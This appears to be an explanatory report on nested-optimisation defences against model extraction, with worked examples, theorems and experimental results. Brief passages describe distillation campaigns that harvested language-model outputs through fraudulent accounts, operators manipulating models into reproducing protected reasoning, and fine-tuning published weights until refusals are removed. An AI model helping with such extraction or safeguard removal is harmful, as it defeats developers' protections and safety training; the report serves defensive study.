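# Defending a machine-learning model by nested optimisation while keeping it accurate for users

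## What these defences protect and why the problem is nested

A company that has trained a good machine-learning model often keeps it on its own servers and charges customers for its answers to their inputs. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can train a copy of the model on them, which is called model extraction or model stealing. Nested-optimisation defences are designed to counter this threat and a few related ones. The defender alters what the model gives out, choosing the alteration by working out in advance what an attacker would learn from it, while keeping the answers accurate for ordinary customers. The problem is nested because the attacker's optimisation problem is part of the defender's.

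### A prediction service and its clone

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A customer who sends it a photograph of an animal might receive the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. This list is called the posterior. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the prediction services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned such probabilities along with the predicted category.

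The extra numbers make a model quick and cheap to copy. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes a weighted sum of the $d$ features of an input, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. An attacker can reverse the conversion, so each answer gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and the constant), and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to recover the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on Amazon's service as a stand-in victim, then copied it in 70 seconds with 650 queries. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per thousand queries.

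To copy a larger model, the attacker usually trains a model of its own instead of solving equations. The attacker chooses inputs, records the answer to each, and trains on these pairs until the two models give matching answers. In this report, the original model is the accurate one that the defender owns. The released model is the one people can query, which may be the original with its answers perturbed or a replacement. The clone is the attacker's copy, and the query distribution describes which inputs the attacker sends. Attackers may want a clone to save on fees, but Tramèr and colleagues also list learning about private training data and studying a spam or fraud filter in order to evade it.

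Language models face the same problem at a different scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The "distillation" in that title means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a weaker model on a stronger one. Most of it is legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Training requires a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ lie from the teacher's probabilities $p$, and two are common in this literature. Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, is the average negative logarithm of the student's class probabilities, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. When the target is a bare label, only the correct class counts, so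 cross-entropy is large if the student gives that class a tiny probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, is the cross-entropy minus the part that would remain even for a perfect student. It is zero exactly when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it generally changes if they swap places.

With the animal posterior above as teacher and a student that outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cross-entropy is about 0.887 and the KL divergence about 0.085 (in natural logarithms). The difference is the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student, so an attacker copying fixed outputs can use either loss. A defender who changes the teacher's outputs has to choose more carefully, because changing $p$ can also change the entropy.

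### Why not withhold the answers, or spoil them?

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label, without the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models defended this way. They needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space for a variety of model types. The defence also deprives honest customers of information they may have been paying for, such as whether the model is 51% or 99% confident in a diagnosis.

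Distorting a model's answers works against a clone trained on them, but customers receive the same distorted answers. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, give a small example. Their original model splits three-dimensional space into two classes with a flat plane, and the defence passes the model's score through a sine wave before answering. In one setting, the returned labels agreed with the original model 86% of the time, while a clone trained on those labels agreed with it 92% of the time. The defence harmed customers more than the attacker because the errors fell symmetrically around the boundary, so the clone's training could average them out. In a second setting, with a gentler wave and more lopsided queries, agreement was 98% for the returned labels and 90% for the clone. Xian and colleagues changed the queries and the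 distortion together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the distortion alone. Still, the second defence gave users more accurate labels and the attacker a less accurate clone, and a defender would want to search deliberately for this kind of gap between the two.

A defender who could recognise attackers could give bad answers only to them and largely avoid this problem. Many defences try to do this, assuming that attackers' inputs look unlike those of real users. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that this assumption is getting weaker, because large models train on broad public data and attackers can get similar data. Attackers can also deliberately mix their queries with other traffic. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic on a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts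 at once and mixed its copying with unrelated customer requests.

Some copying can still be detected. In the same report, Anthropic describes the volume and structure of the copying prompts as distinct from normal use. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that the company's newer methods cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99%. Even with that cut, between 160,000 and 1.6 million of February's 16 million exchanges would have got through. A defender still has to send many answers without knowing who will use them, so it needs answers that are useful to read but poor for training models.

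### The leader moves first

The order of moves matters because the defender decides how the released model will answer before the attacker trains a clone on those answers. Once the answers have left the server, the defender cannot take them back.

Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934 for firms competing in a market. A leader commits to a decision, and a follower sees it and chooses its own best response, so a sensible leader takes that response into account when deciding. In a standard example, an authority setting a road toll has to work out which routes drivers would choose at each toll it considers. Some drivers will switch to the free road once the toll goes up, so the authority would overestimate its revenue if it relied on today's traffic.

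Written as mathematics, this is a bi-level problem. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, give the general form with constraints at both levels. Without them it is

$$\min_x \; F(x, y^*(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y \; G(x, y),$$

where "arg min" stands for the values of $y$ that make $G$ smallest.

| Symbol | Toll road | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
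| $x$ | the toll | the settings of the released model: its weights, or the rule that perturbs its answers |
| $y$ | the drivers' routes | the weights of the clone |
| $G(x,y)$ | the drivers' cost in time and money | the mismatch between the clone's answers and the released ones, averaged over the query distribution |
| $y^*(x)$ | the routes drivers settle on at toll $x$ | the clone after training on the answers released under $x$ |
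| $F(x,y)$ | the authority's revenue with a minus sign | the users' loss of accuracy, minus $\lambda$ times the clone's error |

The trade-off weight $\lambda$ in the last row sets how much user accuracy the defender will give up for a given amount of clone error. Some defenders omit $\lambda$ and limit the damage to users instead, as *BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) does.

The defender's choice $x$ affects $F$ directly, through what users receive, and indirectly, through the clone. A toy example shows why the defender must account for the indirect effect. Suppose the original model always answers 0, the released model answers $x$, and the clone learns a constant answer $y$. The attacker minimises $(y-x)^2$. The defender minimises $x^2 - \lambda y^2$, where the first term is the users' error and the second rewards error in the clone. A defender who treats the clone as fixed minimises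 only $x^2$, so sets $x=0$ and releases the original model unchanged, whatever $\lambda$ is. A defender who anticipates the attacker's reply, $y^*(x)=x$, minimises $(1-\lambda)x^2$ instead. Doing nothing is still best when $\lambda<1$, but when $\lambda>1$ a larger distortion is always better.

A ceiling on $x$ would stop it from growing without limit, but the clone would still have exactly the same error that users see. A defence helps only when the clone's error is larger than the error users see, for instance because attackers query inputs that users rarely send, or because training turns small changes in the answers into larger errors in the clone.

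The textbook leader also knows the follower's objective and options, whereas a real defender does not know what kind of model the attacker will train or on which inputs. The defender therefore simulates an attacker, called the surrogate attacker, inside its own training loop. A defence tuned against the surrogate may not hold against a different attacker.

The follower may have several equally good replies. For example, two clones can match the released answers equally well on the attacker's queries and still differ on the inputs that users care about. Pujara and Sinha set out the two usual conventions for this case. The optimistic one assumes the follower picks the reply that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic one assumes it picks the reply that is worst for the leader. The pessimistic convention seems the natural choice for a security problem, but it is harder to compute because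 searching for the worst of the best replies effectively adds a third level of optimisation.

### Exact opposites, and a third player

Bi-level problems become simpler in the zero-sum, or min-max, case, where the follower's loss is the exact opposite of the part of the leader's objective that it influences. For example, when one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, whatever the chooser gains, the cutter loses, so the cutter makes the worse piece as large as possible. Ties between the follower's best replies don't matter in this case, because they all leave the leader equally well off.

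Extraction is almost, but not exactly, zero-sum. The attacker wants the clone to match the released answers, since those are all it can see, while the defender wants the clone to differ from the original model. If the released model differs from the original, these goals are no longer exactly opposed, and a clone can fit its training data perfectly and still be a poor copy. Cheng and colleagues begin with the bi-level formulation and then train with a min-max one, in which both sides compare the clone with the released model. Toll-setting is not zero-sum either, because a driver who stays at home reduces the authority's revenue without receiving that money.

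The third kind of problem adds a level. Giovannelli, Kent and Vicente (2025), in *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization*, write the general tri-level form as

$$\min_x f_1(x,y,z) \;\; \text{s.t.} \;\; (y,z) \in \arg\min_{y,z} f_2(x,y,z) \;\; \text{s.t.} \;\; z \in \arg\min_z f_3(x,y,z).$$

The top player anticipates a middle player, who anticipates a bottom one. *A Robust Power Grid Defense Model* (2018) describes an example from electricity grids. A defender with a limited budget decides which lines and generators to protect with patrols, fences or alarms. An attacker with limited capacity then strikes critical components. Finally, the grid operator re-dispatches generation to keep losses down. The attacker chooses targets with this response in mind, so the defender has to anticipate both.

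In extraction, the third level appears when the attacker has no suitable inputs to send. The attacker then trains a generator, a second model that invents queries, to produce inputs on which the clone and the released model still disagree. The released model is $x$, the clone $y$ and the generator $z$. The number of levels doesn't determine whether the problem is zero-sum, so a three-level problem can also be min-max throughout.

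### Other things worth protecting

The same construction works for other assets once the inner player changes.

Membership inference is an attack that uses a model's answers to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes it as exploiting differences between the model's predictions on inputs inside and outside its training set. If the training set was a cancer clinic's patient list, membership alone reveals a person's diagnosis. In the nested problem, the inner player is a classifier that guesses "member" or "non-member" from the model's posterior, meaning its predicted class probabilities.

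In evasion, the attacker makes a small change to an input, often one that a person would not notice, to make the model get it wrong. The defender is protecting correct behaviour rather than a secret. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change within a size limit, and the outer problem is to train the model to answer correctly despite it.

A model's safeguards also need protection, because anyone who has its weights can remove them. If a developer trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights, others can train it further (fine-tune it) until it stops refusing. The defender looks for weights that make malicious fine-tuning largely ineffective while keeping the model useful for everything else.

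Finally, these defences protect the text that a language model writes, which can be used to train a rival even without the model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. In this case the defender alters the text, and the inner player is a student model that trains on it.

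## Stating the problem and checking that it can be solved

A defender who uses the bi-level form has to decide how much harm to users is acceptable and how to measure it. The defender also has to check that the problem is worth solving, because under some conditions the attacker will end up with a copy as good as the answers customers receive, whichever model is released.

### A hard limit or a penalty

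Mori and colleagues put a ceiling on the harm. Let $f$ be the original model, $g_\theta$ the released model with settings $\theta$, and $h_w$ the clone with weights $w$. Users' inputs follow a distribution $Q$, and the attacker's queries follow a distribution $P$. The defender solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[\ell_o\big(f(X),\,h_{w^*(\theta)}(X)\big)\big]$$

subject to

$$w^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[\ell_a\big(g_\theta(X),\,h_w(X)\big)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[\ell_c\big(f(X),\,g_\theta(X)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

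Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the distribution written below it, and each $\ell$ measures the mismatch between two answers. The defender maximises the clone's error on users' inputs. The first condition describes the attacker, who trains the clone on the released model's answers to the attacker's queries and never sees $f$. The second condition keeps the released model within $\varepsilon$ of the original on average over users' inputs. The original model always meets this second condition, so the problem has at least one feasible solution.

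The alternative is to drop the ceiling and minimise a weighted sum,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_c(f,g_\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_o(f,h_{w^*(\theta)})\big],$$

where the trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplies the clone's error. The two versions are related but not equivalent. Suppose a released model minimises the weighted sum and costs users an amount $c$. It then also solves the capped problem with $\varepsilon=c$, since any model that hurt the clone more at no greater cost to users would have had a better weighted sum as well.

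The reverse can fail, as in the earlier toy example, where the defender distorted either not at all or without limit and no weight reliably produces a moderate distortion $x$. If the defender instead maximises the clone's error subject to the ceiling $x^2\le\varepsilon$, it sets $x=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

A ceiling is also easier to explain to customers, because $\varepsilon$ is in the same units as the error they see, whereas the same $\lambda$ may reduce accuracy by very different amounts on two datasets. The weighted sum is simpler to train because it has no side condition to enforce. With either approach, an average can hide large errors for a few users. A mean squared error of 1 could come from an error of 1 for every user, or from an error of 10 for one user in a hundred and none for the rest.

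### Measuring the cost to users

For a classifier, the choice of $\ell_c$ determines which customers the defence protects. Four measures are common or obvious candidates, but each leaves some customers unprotected.

| Measure | What it guarantees | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top class on test inputs | The most likely class is right about as often as before | Users who act on the probabilities, and users with rare kinds of input that barely affect the average |
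| Preserved top class | Every answer has the same most likely class as the original's | Users who need to know how sure the model is: "cat" at 0.7 may become "cat" at 0.4 |
| Distance between posteriors | No probability moves far | Users near a tie: a change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 is tiny but reverses the answer |
| Calibration | Of the inputs given 70%, about 70% belong to that class | Users who need an answer specific to their input: a model that returns the overall class frequencies every time is calibrated |

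Early defences preserved accuracy by leaving the model's top class unchanged. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) adds a layer that distorts the probabilities without reducing accuracy, ideally giving the attacker nothing useful beyond the final label. That still gives attackers a lot, since they can train on labels alone. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) raises this objection to all accuracy-preserving defences.

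*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) uses both classification error on a test set and a limit on the $\ell_1$ distance of every answer, which is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. If the animal posterior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 became 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the distance would be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. Limiting every answer avoids the averaging problem, and the paper argues that this guarantee helps benign users even when the top class is unchanged.

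Small probabilities are harder to protect. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) argues that the probabilities must keep a certain level of confidence to remain useful, and adds noise to the low ones on the grounds that they matter less. That is probably right for sorting holiday photographs, but a doctor who wants to rule out a rare tumour may care more about whether its probability is 0.1% or 3% than about the most likely diagnosis.

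### When no defence can work

Mori and colleagues prove that the defender gains almost nothing under a few plausible conditions. Attackers and users must send inputs from the same region, the attacker's class of models must be able to represent whatever the defender releases, and the defender must measure the clone's error and the users' error in the same way ($\ell_o=\ell_c$). The attacker's loss $\ell_a$ must also be zero when two answers are equal and positive otherwise, as squared error is.

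1. The attacker could choose a clone identical to the released model, which would bring its training loss to zero.
2. The loss is never negative, so every clone that minimises it has zero loss and must equal the released model on essentially all of the attacker's queries.
3. Users' inputs cover the same region, so the clone equals the released model there too.
4. The clone's error on users' inputs is therefore the released model's own error, which the ceiling holds to at most $\varepsilon$.

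The third step works if the models are continuous, as most neural networks are, but the paper does not state this condition. Without it, the clone could differ from the released model at isolated points that one distribution produces with positive probability and the other never produces, even though the two distributions cover the same region.

The result assumes an attacker who has unlimited queries and trains perfectly, so it doesn't rule out a defence that makes copying slower or more expensive. Cheng and colleagues claim to defend a model without assuming that the attacker's queries are unusual. For any such claim to hold, some other condition of the theorem must fail. For instance, the attacker might run out of queries or use a model too simple to reproduce the released one.

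A second theorem covers the opposite extreme, in which users and attackers never send similar inputs. Inputs and answers are single numbers. Users' inputs lie in an interval $[a,b]$, and the attacker's lie in $[c,d]$, entirely to the right of it. The outputs of the original model and the clone can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, but the released model can be any function. The defender gives users the exact answer $f(x)$ and gives the attacker $f(x)+C$ for some large constant $C$.

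The clone learns $f+C$ on the attacker's interval. Moving left from $c$ to a user's input $x$, the clone can fall by at most $L(c-x)$ and the original can rise by at most the same amount, so

$$h(x)-f(x)\;\ge\; C-2L(c-x)\;\ge\; C-2L(c-a).$$

The defender can make $C$ as large as it likes, so the clone's error on users' inputs has no upper limit. (The integral in the published proof runs over the wrong interval, but the inequality above is enough to establish the claim.)

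Real defenders can't do this. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits the error. A real released model usually can't jump from accurate answers to absurd ones at an exact boundary, and an attacker would notice a house price that was wrong by a billion dollars. The approach would also work only if the attacker couldn't obtain a single realistic input. In practice, though, the defender can still cause more error when the two sets of inputs overlap less.

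### A case with a findable optimum

Even when a good defence exists, a defender may fail to find it, because bi-level problems usually have many local optima. Mori and colleagues identify one case where this cannot happen. Both sides use kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples. The released model is

$$g_\theta(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{M}\theta_s\,k(x,x_s),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the defender's training inputs and $k$ is a similarity score. The attacker fits a model of the same kind by ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty $\rho$ on large models.

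Ridge regression has an exact solution. If the matrix $K_1$ holds the similarities between the attacker's queries, and $K_2$ the similarities between those queries and the defender's training inputs, the released answers are $K_2\theta$ and the clone's weights are

$$w^*(\theta)=(K_1+\rho I)^{-1}K_2\,\theta .$$

The formula gives the attacker's reply to every $\theta$, so the inner problem no longer has to be solved separately. The reply is linear in $\theta$, so the clone's predictions on users' inputs are $A\theta$ for some fixed matrix $A$, and its mean squared error is a quadratic function of $\theta$. The users' loss of accuracy is also quadratic in $\theta$, so the defender maximises one quadratic function subject to a limit on another.

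With a single setting $\theta$, the problem is to find the highest point of a U-shaped curve on an interval, which is always at one of the two ends, so checking both is enough. With many settings, the interval becomes an ellipsoid and the highest point still lies on its surface, so the best defence uses the whole allowance $\varepsilon$. The surface has infinitely many points to check, but when there is only one quadratic constraint, a known method finds the best one by solving an eigenvalue problem, in time that grows with the cube of $M$.

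The optimiser solves the problem exactly, so it finds the best available $\theta$ for the given sample of inputs. If the resulting defence barely degrades the clone, the cause is the problem itself.

### Shifted wine and unfamiliar digits

The kernel experiment predicted quality scores for about 4,900 white wines from 11 chemical features each. Mori and colleagues shifted the attacker's 300 queries away from users' inputs by adding random noise with a chosen average to every feature, and repeated each setting 50 times. The defence reduced the clone's accuracy most when the shift was large. A clone trained on the undefended model stayed accurate even at large shifts, so the shift alone did not cause the loss of accuracy. Rounding the model's answers to whole numbers gave almost no protection.

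The defence made the model modestly less accurate for users. At a shift of 0.5, the released model's mean squared error on 500 test wines was 1.477, against 1.377 for the original. The defence also remained effective when the attacker drew 300 fresh queries from the same shifted distribution, so the defender would not have to recompute it for each new batch.

A second experiment used neural networks, images of handwritten digits, and a gradient-based algorithm instead of the exact solution. Users sent the digits 0 to 2, while the attacker sent 0 to 2, 1 to 3, or 7 to 9. The defence lowered the clone's accuracy by about 20 percentage points only when the attacker sent 7 to 9, which shared no digits with the users' inputs. In that case, the released model was right on 98.47% of users' inputs, compared with 99.05% for the original.

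These results agree with both theorems, but the favourable case is strange because the attacker tries to copy a model that reads the digits 0, 1 and 2 by sending it only 7s, 8s and 9s. The attacker had also pre-trained its model on 12,600 labelled digits. A real attacker could have held some of these back to test its model, noticed the drop in accuracy and discarded the poisoned answers. In both experiments, the defender also knew the attacker's model and training settings in detail.

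### The break-even line

Xian and colleagues compare defences on one chart. The horizontal axis is the server's utility, which for plain labels is the share of a user's queries that get the label the original model would give. The vertical axis is the adversary's utility, the share of test inputs on which the clone agrees with the original. Each pairing of a defence with an attack gives one point, and a set of these points forms what the paper calls an adversary-benignity curve. Users and the attacker do equally well on the 45-degree line. A defender wants points below it, as with the second sine-wave defence described earlier.

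The paper then constructs a defence that lies exactly on the line. The original model sorts inputs into two classes, and the server returns only labels. The defender picks a region that contains, say, 10% of the queries and answers those by tossing a fair coin. Half the answers in that region are wrong, so 95% of all answers are right.

The defender has to choose the region so that a second model in the same class gives the opposite label everywhere inside it and agrees with the original everywhere else. An attacker who minimises average error can't tell the two models apart, because both disagree with the released labels 5% of the time. The clone agrees with the original 100% of the time if the attacker picks the original and 90% if the attacker picks the second model. With even odds, its expected agreement is 95%, the same as the users'.

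The average does not show that half of these attackers get a perfect copy. An attacker who knew anything else about the original, such as a few correct labels inside the region, could break the tie. The theorem also does not prove that the line is a limit, since it covers only one defence against one kind of attacker.

Xian and colleagues compared the theory with published results for an earlier defence that flips labels near the boundary between classes. With 1,000 queries, users' agreement was around 90% and the clone's around 62%. By 20,000 queries, both were approaching 80%, which they interpret as a good match with the theory. But that defence flipped labels with probability 0.48, and the theory requires exactly one half. An appendix to their paper shows that if the defender flips every label with a fixed probability below one half, an attacker can recover the original model exactly,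 because the correct label is still returned more often than not. The clone's agreement may therefore rise above 80% with more queries.

Who moves first also affects where the points fall. In the paper's own optimisation problem, the attacker designs its queries anticipating the defence, and the server then picks from a fixed set of distortions. When the authors tested this on images of the digits 2 and 8, almost all the points lay above the line, in the attacker's favour. They attribute this to the formulation, which optimises the queries for the attacker.

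### When users and attackers send the same inputs

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) study the case that looks worst for the defender, where users and attackers draw queries from the same distribution. Their model privacy framework also sets a hard limit. Among defences whose average utility loss for users is at most $U$, the best is the one with the highest privacy level. The privacy level is the lowest error an attacker can guarantee across every original model in some class, choosing from a given collection of attacks. It therefore describes the model that is hardest to copy, and a particular company's model could be easier to copy.

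Their first theorem concerns an attacker who uses $k$-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts by averaging the answers to the $k$ most similar queries. Averaging removes much of the noise if the defender adds it independently to each answer, but none of it if the defender adds the same constant to every answer. Adding a constant therefore keeps the clone's error at the order of $U$, the largest order any defence can achieve.

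Suppose inputs have two features, the original model is reasonably smooth, the attacker sends 10,000 queries, and $U$ is 0.25. Ignoring constant factors, the clone's squared error is about 0.0001 with no defence, 0.005 with independent noise and 0.25 with the constant. The last figure equals the users' error, so even the best possible defence adds no more error to the clone than to the answers users receive. An attacker who knew the correct answer to a few queries could also estimate the constant and subtract it.

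The defender can do much better if it knows that the attacker fits polynomials and selects their order with a standard statistical criterion. A defence called Order Disguise collects the whole batch of queries, then adds a polynomial of higher order than the original model's. The attacker's criterion selects the higher order, so the clone reproduces the disguise along with the model. Against this attacker, the ratio of the clone's error to the users' error can grow without limit as the number of queries, $n$, rises. When inputs follow a bell curve, the ratio grows at least as fast as $(\ln n)^2$.

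The apparent contradiction with the theorem of Mori and colleagues arises because the two papers measure harm to users differently. In the model privacy framework, harm to users is the error at the inputs they send, while the clone's error is averaged over all possible inputs. The disguise is small at the $n$ queried points and enormous at rare, extreme inputs, which a batch of $n$ queries almost never contains. The clone's extra error comes from those extreme inputs, and on ordinary inputs the clone can be about as accurate as the answers users received. An attacker who did not fit high-order polynomials would avoid the amplification entirely.

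In simulations, Wang and colleagues compared four defences with no defence on a simple quadratic function. They set the users' mean squared error at 0.25 for each defence. Order Disguise was the only defence that left the clone with a larger error than the users had. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to copy the function perfectly.

The guarantees are weaker when the defender doesn't know the attacker's method. For smooth functions, noise that stays correlated over long sequences of answers slows copying more than independent noise does, but the clone's error still shrinks towards zero as the attacker makes more queries. For a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and returns only labels, flipping labels independently at random, at any rate below one half, has essentially no effect on how fast the model can be copied. Moving the boundary by a constant amount keeps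 the clone's error at the same order as the users' error, so the defence again breaks even.

The paper's largest test protects a hate-speech detector built on a language model and trained on 159,566 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, an attacker could make a clone with 85% accuracy using 1,000 queries. These would cost $10 at an assumed one cent each, while labelling the original training data at that price would cost over $1,000. The defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and raises its probability in every answer. With this defence, the clone put most comments in one class, and its F1 score, which is low when a detector misses most of the toxic comments, fell close to zero.

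Honest customers receive the same shift. If most comments are harmless, the released model is also more likely to call toxic ones harmless, and this barely affects an average over all comments. A moderator who bought the service to find the toxic minority would lose the most, so for this defence, how harm to users is measured matters as much as the limit set on it.

### Services that return only decisions

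Some services use predictions to make decisions but reveal only the decisions. For example, a video platform might predict how likely a user is to click on each type of video, solve an optimisation problem with those predictions, and show only the resulting selection. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, ask whether an attacker can recover the hidden predictor from such decisions. Ordinary classifiers that return only a label are a special case of this setting.

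The answer depends on the constraints that the decisions must satisfy. Suppose a system predicts a cost or benefit for each of several items and can take any fraction of each. If no constraint links the items, it takes all of every item with a predicted benefit and leaves the rest. The decisions then reveal only the sign of each prediction, so doubling all the predictions for one item would not change the decisions.

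A budget too small for all the items forces the system to choose among them, so its choices also reveal how the predictions compare. For linear predictors, the authors prove that any model that matches every decision must equal the hidden one up to a positive scaling factor, provided a geometric condition holds. Such a budget satisfies this condition. Multiplying all costs by the same positive number never changes a decision, so the attacker does not need to know the factor. The proof assumes that the attacker can query any context, meaning any set of user features.

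An attacker learns most from queries where the best decision is about to change. The proposed defence therefore leaves clear-cut decisions unchanged. When the vector of predicted costs lies within an angle $\delta$ of the region where a neighbouring decision would be optimal, the system picks at random among the eligible decisions. It then stores that choice for that set of candidates, so the attacker can't average out the randomness by repeating a query.

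User cost here is regret, the extra predicted cost of the altered decision compared with the best one. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\; D\,\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\|c(X)\|,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two corner points of the set of possible decisions and $\|c(X)\|$ is the length of the predicted cost vector. They measure the clone's error as the angle between its predicted costs and the true predicted costs, and prove a lower bound,

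$$\text{average angle}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\psi(X)\Big(1-\frac{1}{m(X)}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\psi(X)$ is the angle to the nearest neighbouring region and $m(X)$ is the number of decisions the defence chooses among. For a clear-cut decision, $m$ is 1 and the contribution to the guaranteed error is zero. Wherever $m$ exceeds 1, $\psi$ is at most $\delta$. The guaranteed error is therefore at most $\delta$ times the share of contexts near a boundary, so a defence that barely affects users also guarantees very little. Regret and angles have different units, so there is no equivalent of the 45-degree line for judging whether the exchange is worthwhile.

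The lower bound also holds only for an attacker whose clone treats the altered decisions as optimal in almost every context. In simulations with $\delta=0.0015$, about a tenth of a degree, three query strategies produced less accurate clones after 3,000 queries than they did against an undefended system, but the errors were still falling with more queries. On real data from a short-video service, an attack that concentrated on boundaries was more accurate than a second attack when regret was lowest, but its error rose more sharply as the defence became stronger. That attack treated the altered answers as correct. An attacker who knew about the defence could give less weight to answers near a boundary. The authors leave attackers who model the defence to future work.

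## Learning to perturb the model's answers

Mori and colleagues could calculate the attacker's reply exactly because both sides in their example used kernel regression. No such formula exists for neural networks, and a clone of an image classifier can have more than 100 million weights, so defenders of these models approximate the reply. Some compute a separate perturbation for each query, based on how the answer would change a clone's next training step. Others learn one rule in advance and apply it to every answer, which takes almost no computation once the service is running.

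### How an answer moves a clone

A neural network learns in small steps. For each answer it has collected, the attacker's software calculates which small change to the clone's weights would reduce the mismatch fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. This direction is the gradient of the loss with a minus sign. If the attacker uses cross-entropy, it is

$$u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k\,g_k = G^{\top}y ,$$

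where $y_k$ is the probability that the answer gives to class $k$, and $g_k$ is the direction that would raise the clone's log-probability for class $k$ fastest. The matrix $G$ has these $K$ directions as its rows, so it has one column for every weight in the clone.

Each class pulls the clone in its own direction, in proportion to the probability the answer gives that class. If the answer is 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 fox, the clone moves by the sum of 0.7 times the cat pull, 0.2 times the dog pull and 0.1 times the fox pull. If the defender releases a different posterior $\tilde y$, the clone moves along $G^{\top}\tilde y$ instead.

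Looking one step ahead is much easier than simulating the attacker's whole training run. But a bad step doesn't guarantee a bad clone, since later steps may correct it. The defender also can't see the clone's weights, so it has to compute $G$ on a surrogate attacker.

### Turning the step away from its true direction

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, introduced a defence called MAD, short for "maximizing angular deviation". For each query, it looks for the answer that turns the clone's step furthest from its true direction:

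$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\|\frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\|G^{\top}\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\|G^{\top}y\|}\right\|^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde y-y\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The new answer must also be a valid posterior, with non-negative entries that sum to 1. The objective equals $2(1-\cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two steps. It is 0 if the steps point in the same direction, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

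Standard gradient methods do badly here because the search would start from the true answer $y$, where the objective is at its minimum. The objective rises in every direction from there, so the result depends heavily on the first move. Orekondy and colleagues instead use a two-stage heuristic.

1. Try each of the $K$ answers that put all the probability on one class, and keep the one that turns the step furthest. Call it $y^*$.
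2. Release the mixture $\tilde y=(1-\alpha)y+\alpha y^*$, with $\alpha$ as large as the distance limit allows: $\alpha=\min(\varepsilon/\|y-y^*\|,\,1)$.

(The published pseudocode has "max" in place of "min", which would ignore the limit and always replace the whole answer.)

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 in $\ell_1$ distance and, for the animal posterior $y$ above, the answer "certainly a fox" would turn the step furthest. The distance from $y$ to that answer is $0.7+0.2+0.9=1.8$, so $\alpha = 0.6/1.8 = 1/3$. The user receives about 0.47 cat, 0.13 dog and 0.40 fox, and the top class is still cat. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.9, $\alpha$ would be 1/2 and the model would report 0.35 cat and 0.55 fox, which changes the top class to fox.

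By the same arithmetic, if the original model is certain, every other single-class answer is at a distance of 2, so $\alpha=\varepsilon/2$. The true class then keeps more than half the probability as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and loses its lead once $\varepsilon$ passes 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Orekondy and colleagues describe values between 0.95 and 0.99 as reasonable. At 0.99, a photograph that the model recognised with certainty would be given a probability of 50.5% for the true class and 49.5% for another, so the user would get the right label but an almost useless probability.

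Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD on six image classifiers against four attacks, each using 50,000 queries. The strongest attack, KnockoffNets, sends ordinary images that need not resemble the original model's training data. For example, it sent handwritten letters to copy a classifier of handwritten digits. That copy was 99.1% accurate without a defence and 69.8% accurate with MAD, which lowered accuracy for users by less than one percentage point. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, MAD reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and accuracy for users by two points. The defence did much worse when it picked the single-class answer at random, so the direction of the distortion mattered as well as its size.

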